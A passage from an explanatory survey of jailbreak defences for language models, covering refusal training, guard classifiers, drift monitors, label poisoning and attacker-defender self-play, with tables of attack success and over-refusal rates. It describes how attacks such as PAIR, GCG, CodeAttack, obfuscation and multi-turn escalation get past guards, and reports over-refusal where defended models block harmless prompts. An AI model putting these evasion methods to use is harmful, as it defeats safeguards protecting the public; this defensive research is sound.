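The score $s$ depends on the head's query, the numbers that determine which earlier parts of the text the head draws on. Since $\tanh(s)$ lies between −1 and 1, the method can scale a head's output by a factor between one fifth and five.

The researchers first learn the scaling for all heads, then choose the most useful 20% while continuing to adjust it, and finally refine it for those heads alone. The training data in this experiment was just 15 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals, and 15 harmless requests, paired with the original model's answers. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt.

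A model can't learn what jailbreaks look like from fifteen plain requests, so any gain must come mainly from refusals it had already learned. The researchers tested the method on five models with nine kinds of harmful prompt, and the table averages the results over the models.

| Harmful prompts | Refused by the original models | Refused after training on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90% | 99% |
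| Handwritten jailbreaks | 57% | 94% |
| PAIR | 49% | 94% |
| Six methods that search for strings, including GCG | 74% | 97% |
| All nine kinds | 71.2% | 96.4% |

The adjustment increased over-refusal only slightly. The researchers measured this with XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about shooting a goal in football. The original models refused 8.6% of these prompts on average, and the adjusted ones refused 10.3%. The share of ordinary prompts that received a helpful answer fell from 99.1% to 98.5%.

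This is the best evidence that refusals can carry over to unfamiliar exploits, but six of the nine kinds of prompt in the test come from closely related methods that use a model's internals to search for effective strings. The test also has no separate category for requests hidden in code, written in another language or spread over several turns.

Training on a mixture of five plain requests, five handwritten jailbreaks and five GCG attacks gave almost the same average refusal rate as training on 15 plain requests, but some individual rates changed a lot. On the DeepSeek model, refusals of handwritten jailbreaks fell from 93% with plain requests alone to 73% with the mixture, even though the mixture included handwritten jailbreaks. On OpenChat they fell from 85% to 74%. Training only on 15 handwritten jailbreaks gave the best average, 98.3%, with over-refusal of 11.1%. So jailbreak examples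 can still help, but the choice of data matters a lot when there are so few examples.

The researchers also ran PAIR directly against the adjusted models, so it could reword each prompt in response to their refusals. The refusal rate dropped from 94% to 82%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples shows why refusal rates mean little without a measure of over-refusal. Five models with all their weights retrained on the mixed data refused 96.1% of attacks, almost exactly as many as with AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary prompts. Four of them did no better than guessing on MMLU. The fifth, Gemma 3, still answered 96.4% of ordinary prompts, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 18.4%. These runs used far less data than a developer would, so they are a limited test of refusal training.

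### Training a model to refuse without its usual warning signal

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to resist the attacks. HarmBench (2024) used it to train a model with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of GCG attacks, continually updates them against the model as it learns, and trains the model to refuse them. This takes a lot of compute because GCG has to try a huge number of strings.

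Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found a cheaper substitute for the attacks. They defined the refusal feature of each layer as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks all tended to shift activations in the opposite direction to this feature. When the researchers reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. This is consistent with the shared weakness that Ball and colleagues found. It also suggests that a developer can imitate many attacks at once by removing the feature, without writing any jailbreaks.

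Their method, ReFAT, works as follows.

1. Take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and compute the refusal feature in every layer.
2. Give the model a harmful request and, in a set share of cases, remove the feature from its activations as it processes the request.
3. Train the model to produce a refusal anyway, so that it learns to use other signs of harm.
4. Train it on harmless requests in the normal way, so that it keeps giving useful answers.
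5. Recompute the feature every four training steps, because training changes the activations.

After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 prompts from XSTest. The table gives attack success rates, then the share of XSTest prompts the model did not answer.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Feature removed | XSTest refusals |
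|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
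| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 20.0% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 11.6% |

The R2D2 rows show some transfer between attack families. Training Mistral against GCG also cut the success rate of PAIR from 70% to 40% and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 73% to 19%. But XSTest refusals rose from 7.6% to 20%, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests in general.

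ReFAT did better than R2D2 against most attacks, refused fewer harmless prompts, and by the researchers' count used about 1/1,700 as much computing. Its results are an unusual held-out-family test because its training included none of the attack families. The figures probably understate over-refusal a little, because the researchers measured it on 100 XSTest prompts after training the model on 150 others of the same type.

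*Steering Beyond the Support* also avoids relying on known jailbreaks. It argues that defences which adjust a model's activations fail on unseen attacks because they depend on a fixed training set. Its method instead simulates the activations of a jailbroken model.

The jailbreaks that still worked against ReFAT fit the pessimistic account. Some GCG strings made the Llama model give the harmful information in Italian or very informal English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied language. A developer who follows this advice is again collecting examples of each form a request can take.

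### Disguises that hide the harm from the model

In that table, ordinary refusal training hardly helped Llama 3 against PAIR, whose success rate was 29.9% before the training and 29.1% after. But when Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary conversations, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 5%. Both groups took their harmful requests from the same public collection.

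One likely explanation is that the second model learned to refuse more broadly. XSTest refusals barely rose in the first study, from 2.8% to 3.6%, but more than doubled in the second, from 10.9% to 23.9%. Yu and colleagues trained on XSTest prompts, which teaches a model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The studies also used different judges and slightly different models, so over-refusal may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who compared only the success rates would conclude that refusal training carries over to PAIR in one case and not in the other, and miss that the second model had become much more cautious.

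Chua and colleagues also tested their own method, HARC, which trains the model so that the harm and refusal signals appear together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how strongly the activations point in each direction. For a harmful request, the training penalises the model by

$$L = \max(0,\,m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the penalty disappears only when both signals reach the level $m$. For a harmless request, it penalises either signal for being positive. The method applies these penalties at the end of the prompt and again at the start of the answer, where the harm signal often returns.

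The next table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data, which apparently contained none of the four attacks. RepBend is another published method that changes a model's activations through training.

| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested fiction | CodeAttack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
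| Ordinary refusal training | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| RepBend | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Refusal training carried over well to three of the four attacks, but CodeAttack succeeded more often after training than before on both models. Averaging the four attacks would have hidden this increase. On Llama, for example, the average success rate fell from 43% to 16%.

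On Qwen, RepBend had the best results against attacks, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in the test. HARC reduced both attack success and over-refusal, but it lowered CodeAttack's success rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Combining HARC with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought CodeAttack's success rate down to 6% on Llama, while XSTest refusals were 10%, about the same as for the original model. On Qwen, the combination still let 19% of CodeAttack prompts through and did worse than HARC alone against the other three attacks.

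CodeAttack is difficult for HARC because HARC strengthens signals that are already present in the prompt, and CodeAttack leaves almost none. Rewording and persona attacks leave at least one of the two signals active, and training can connect it to the other. This may also explain why plain harmful requests were sufficient training data for AttentionSwitch, since most of its test attacks may have left the harm recognisable.

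*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) instead trains models to answer first and then check their own answer, and tests them on seven attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and GCG. An attacker then has to disguise the answer as well as the request. This should be hard for persona and rewording attacks, because both signals return strongly once the model starts answering. Checking the answer may help less against CodeAttack, where the signals remain only moderate even after the model starts answering.

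Multi-turn conversations are another gap. Ball and colleagues excluded them, and Chua and colleagues cite earlier work in which multi-turn attacks got past even strong defences that change a model's activations. A model can refuse every harmful request made in a single prompt and still give the same information piece by piece, because no single turn needs to contain all of it.

Adaptive attackers have also broken defences that did well on fixed prompts. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a model trained to discover new jailbreak strategies succeeded in 73% of its attempts against one published defence and 57% against another.

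For attacks like CodeAttack, Chua and colleagues suggest including examples of the attack when computing the harm and refusal directions, so that the directions also cover harm disguised in that way. A developer can do this only after somebody has found the attack and collected examples. Refusal training can therefore use plain harmful requests to defend against the many exploits that leave the harm recognisable, but it needs new jailbreak examples for those that hide it.

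## Keeping the training data current

How long a new kind of jailbreak keeps working depends on how quickly the developer completes five steps:

1. Notice that a new attack gets through.
2. Label examples of it as jailbreaks.
3. Generate variants, since a few real examples teach a guard little beyond their own wording.
4. Retrain the guard or the model.
5. Check the new version on harmless traffic, and reset its threshold if it blocks too much.

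For a guard, the third and fourth steps can be quick. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) took about two hours to fine-tune each of two small safety classifiers on an Apple computer. Noticing the attack can take far longer, because people who want to keep using a jailbreak don't report it.

Suppose 90 attempts a day use a new technique to get past a guard, the developer takes 20 days to notice, and the other four steps take 5 days in total. About 2,250 attempts get through before the repair. Halving the time to notice would prevent 900 of them, while halving the time for the other four steps would prevent 225.

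Testing and release also add delay. Repairing Fable 5 took up to nineteen days after the government's order, even though the jailbreak was already known by then.

### An early test with six attacks

*Rapid Response*, from 2024, assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, and tested the steps that follow. It measured how much protection a single example of each attack would give, using six known attack strategies and an altered version of each.

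| Strategy | Version the guard learned from | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by a language model (PAIR) | Rewrites the request until the model complies | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
| Nested task | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Changed rules | Asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also asks the model to begin by agreeing |
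| Many examples | Lists many harmful questions with answers | Uses a longer list |
| Gradual escalation | Approaches the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses two simple codes | Uses a different code |

The language model Llama 3.1 70B summarised the strategy in each observed example and wrote 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a guard, Llama Guard 2, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

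The fine-tuned guard cut the average attack success rate across three protected models more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. An attack that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time after a 240-fold cut and about 3% of the time after a 15-fold cut.

The altered versions are variants of the original attacks, although the paper calls them "out-of-distribution". Each one keeps the original's technique, and much of what it adds was already in the training data as part of another attack. The nested-task attack, for example, also used translation, random characters and misspellings, and the cipher attack used encoding. The researchers never left a strategy out of training, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show how well the guard would handle a new family of attacks. The detector in the ten-month test had no examples of two automated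 families, and it missed at least 86% of the successful attacks from them.

In the pattern-matching method, a language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did. A pattern that matches particular characters fails when an attacker changes them, a long-standing weakness of signature detection.

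Most of the guard's improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained it only on repeated copies of the observed examples, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded across both sets. Training with 1,000 variants per strategy reduced that average to 1.3%, even though many of the variants failed to reproduce the strategy or the harmful request.

A quick repair helps most when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do damage, or when people try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for serious ones. It helps little if a single answer can cause great harm, and the developer can't learn in advance from a jailbreak that an attacker saves for a single use.

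### Generating data before the attacks arrive

Sharma and colleagues generate the training data for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from written rules, so they can cover a topic before anyone has attacked it. If the policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new examples, which is easier than relabelling old prompts by hand.

The guards' 95% refusal rate comes from a test on 5,681 jailbreak attempts. These attempts used techniques and text changes that the researchers had kept out of the training variants, which made the test harder than a random split. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and others were designed to defeat guards.

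However, the researchers chose the guards' thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, which may have included the held-out attempts. The test also covered only ten requests, all about chemical weapons. A guard that recognises this subject can detect such requests even when they use many unfamiliar exploits, particularly if a second guard checks the answer. This probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of the ten-month detector, which was trained to detect exploits on any subject.

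People attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours without getting detailed answers to all ten of their target questions. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence that a guard practical enough for a company to use would hold up as well.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the later, usable design and found two kinds of attack that got around it. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model put them together. Obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words.

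The researchers made the first repair without new attack data. They had trained a guard to judge prompts, and they now had it judge the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by passing only suspicious conversations to the larger guard. Later, they replaced the first stage, which flagged those conversations, with a probe on the protected model's activations.

In the next table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

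| System | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One guard for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

At the old rate, attackers would have found about 19 serious weaknesses in the three newer systems combined, but they found 8. The last row alone is weaker evidence, because a system no better than the oldest would show at most one serious weakness in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time, assuming each query had the same small chance of exposing one. The rewards, questions and protected models also varied between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

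The system with the probe needs about 1% extra computing, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But the probe depends on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. That should be quick. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data for the probe and found that more examples didn't improve it, whereas Sharma and colleagues' guards kept improving with more data and more kinds of variant.

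### Noticing an attack without labels

Anthropic learned of the two new kinds of attack because it paid people to report them. For attacks that nobody reports, Leong's monitor, published in June 2026, looks for changes in a guard's own scores, which requires no labels. It stores the scores of a sample of harmless prompts and compares them with the most recent 100 or 200 scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

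$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.3. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

The main test used four guards and five kinds of changed prompt, including paraphrases, mixed languages and GCG attacks. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. All 800 streams set off an alarm, but Leong counted only 86.8% as correct detections. In the rest, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream with no change also set one off. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams set off a false alarm,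 depending on the guard.

Detection is much easier under these conditions than in real traffic, because after the change every prompt is of the new kind and most are harmful. When Leong simulated a steady mixture, a fifth of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs. Another test, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. Jailbreaks can easily make up far less than 4% of real traffic.

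Ordinary variety in traffic also causes false alarms. When the traffic mixed chat, code, stories and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong brought it down to 2.6% by recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic. For CUSUM, one run had false alarms in nearly every stream and another had almost no increase, and Leong did not find out why.

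#### Real jailbreaks without dates

Leong's "temporal" condition, one of five, doesn't measure ageing. Leong inserted 292 jailbreaks from public collections at a fixed point in the stream without using their dates, and some may be older than the guards' training data. The average detection delay for these jailbreaks was 24 to 42 prompts, depending on the guard, against 28 to 86 for machine-written paraphrases of harmful requests. In a smaller test on two guards, the monitor detected the jailbreaks in 17 of 20 streams. The results show that a burst of real jailbreaks changes a guard's scores, but it is still unknown whether the monitor would detect a year of gradual change.

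A score monitor can miss successful attacks because a jailbreak that gets past the guard receives a low score, just as a harmless prompt does. Leong tried 22 GCG attacks that had gotten past one guard, and the monitor on that guard failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

Comparing two guards worked better. The first guard scored 49 GCG attacks as safe. Checking for disagreement with a second guard exposed 37 of them, and using a different second guard exposed 46. The disagreements also give the developer specific prompts to examine, whereas a drift alarm shows only that the traffic has changed. But when an attacker could optimise against both guards at once, 6 of 13 prompts that both had originally flagged got past both.

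#### Adjusting the guard after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a guard could adjust its decisions without new labels after an alarm. The method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, then recalculates when the guard should leave a prompt undecided. The goal is for the guard's set of possible labels to include the correct one 90% of the time.

For one guard, this share fell from 91% to 39.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and the adjustment raised it to 78.5%. For the other three guards, the adjustment recovered at most 10 percentage points on any kind of prompt tested. Old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight.

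Compressing the guards' internal representations to 32 numbers largely fixed this on the public jailbreaks. The share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But the test used only harmless old examples and only harmful new ones, so the results may not carry over to a normal mixture. New labels are a safer basis for changing a guard's decisions.

### Which examples to label and keep

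Malware researchers have studied how to choose which samples to label when they can label only a few. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested a classifier trained on a year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes their remedy, a monthly round of active learning in which analysts label the apps the classifier is least certain about.

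TESSERACT's version of this remedy chose apps with a predicted probability near 50%. Chen and colleagues instead train the classifier to place similar apps close together, then judge uncertainty by comparing an app with known examples. They found this measure more reliable under drift, and performance over seven years was steadier than with earlier methods. The approach makes sense for jailbreaks too, because a prompt from a new family may get a confident "harmless" score even though it resembles nothing in the training data.

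Labelling the uncertain cases may not be enough. *CITADEL* (2025) reports nearly 300,000 new Android malware samples a month, so it also trains on unlabelled apps. It makes small random changes to these apps so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes.

#### Forgetting old data

A classifier trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual solution is to keep a fixed store of old examples and include them in each round of training. Zhang and colleagues argue that in network traffic some of the stored examples become misleading and should be removed.

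Their system first compares the detector's outputs on stored and new traffic using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It keeps old examples that still represent part of the new traffic and selects new examples to label that represent the rest. If the test detects drift, the system discards all the old examples that no longer fit and fills any places left after manual labelling with self-labelled examples.

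The researchers tested it on two public datasets, using correct labels for 1% of new traffic. The table compares it with no updating and three other methods.

| Method | NSL-KDD accuracy | NSL-KDD attacks missed | UNSW-NB15 accuracy | UNSW-NB15 attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 16.6% | 81.8% | 0.8% |
| Store random new examples | 86.5% | 15.4% | 83.7% | 1.8% |
| Limit changes to important weights | 81.7% | 22.6% | 86.6% | 14.3% |
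| Add self-labelled examples | 81.7% | 7.5% | 81.5% | 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 90.5% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 6.1% |

Retraining can evidently make a detector worse. On NSL-KDD, four of the five rival methods in the study were less accurate than a detector that was never updated. On UNSW-NB15, Zhang and colleagues' system was the most accurate because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed about seven times as many attacks as the detector that was never updated. A developer who checked only accuracy would release that update without noticing the extra missed attacks.

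Choosing the right examples to label affected accuracy more than forgetting did. Replacing the selection method with random sampling lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on one dataset and 3.7 on the other, while turning off the extra forgetting lowered it by 1.4 and 1.0.

Forgetting old data should help less with jailbreaks than with network traffic. Old traffic records can give a false picture of what is normal now, but old jailbreak techniques can come back. Near-copies of the same exploit and examples whose labels reflect an abandoned policy are better candidates for deletion. Harmless prompts need refreshing as well, since people keep finding new uses for chatbots.

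#### Wrong and poisoned labels

Label errors can come from the guard itself, as with weekly self-labelling, or from attackers who plant them. Neither *Rapid Response* nor Zhang and colleagues tested planted labels, but generating variants would make the damage worse. If a developer mistakes one harmless prompt for a jailbreak and generates 1,000 variants, the training set gains 1,000 mislabelled examples.

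An attacker could exploit this by reporting a fake jailbreak in a common format, such as a table to fill in, so that the guard learns to block ordinary requests in that format. *Rapid Response* warns in general terms that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it. The easiest protection is for a person to check each original example before a model generates variants of it. The final check on harmless traffic can catch the remaining errors if the sample includes that format.

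### Training an attacker together with the defender

Developers can also train their own attackers instead of waiting for real ones. One language model learns to write attacks and another learns to resist them, so the training data changes as the defender improves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in fixed collections and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

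*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The model's safety improved 17.3% more than that of a defender trained against a fixed attacker, and the paper reports that the attacker discovered "genuinely novel strategies". *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models for the two roles, so the developer can reuse the attacker to test later systems.

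*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a less hopeful result about variety. The attacker first trains alone, on single prompts and then on conversations. The researchers then update the attacker and defender in turn, holding the other model fixed. They also reward the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

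They used a training method called GRPO, in which the attacker makes several attempts at the same harmful request. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, training strengthens or weakens the attempt according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

When four attempts earn rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the last gets a value of about 1.7 and the others get negative values. Training therefore makes the successful attack more likely and the alternatives less likely. Over many rounds, the attacks became increasingly alike, and two published remedies didn't prevent this. The attacker still worked against models it had never trained against, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defender may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

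The rewards probably contributed to this. One measures how well the attacker follows a strategy that the researchers supply, and none is given for inventing a new one. Such a system should be good at producing variants of that strategy and poor at finding new families of attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-Red has more room to explore. It trains against a varied group of defenders at once, across many simulated tasks. The scale is comparable to some of OpenAI's largest post-training reinforcement learning runs. Most of the training concerns prompt injection. In a typical round, GPT-Red may change one search result or file that a defender will use. It can test versions on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

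GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than human attackers did, including with goals and settings that were absent from its training. In one attack, it wrote a search result that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender followed the planted instructions as if they were its own conclusion. This looks more like a new technique than a rewording of an old one. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, so its models are already trained against some of these attacks.

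Alternating training between an attacker and a defender reliably produces variants and can sometimes produce new techniques, but a few striking examples don't show how often new techniques appear. To find out, researchers would need to sort the generated attacks into families, compare them with a catalogue of known ones, and test the defender on families that the attacker it trained against never produced.
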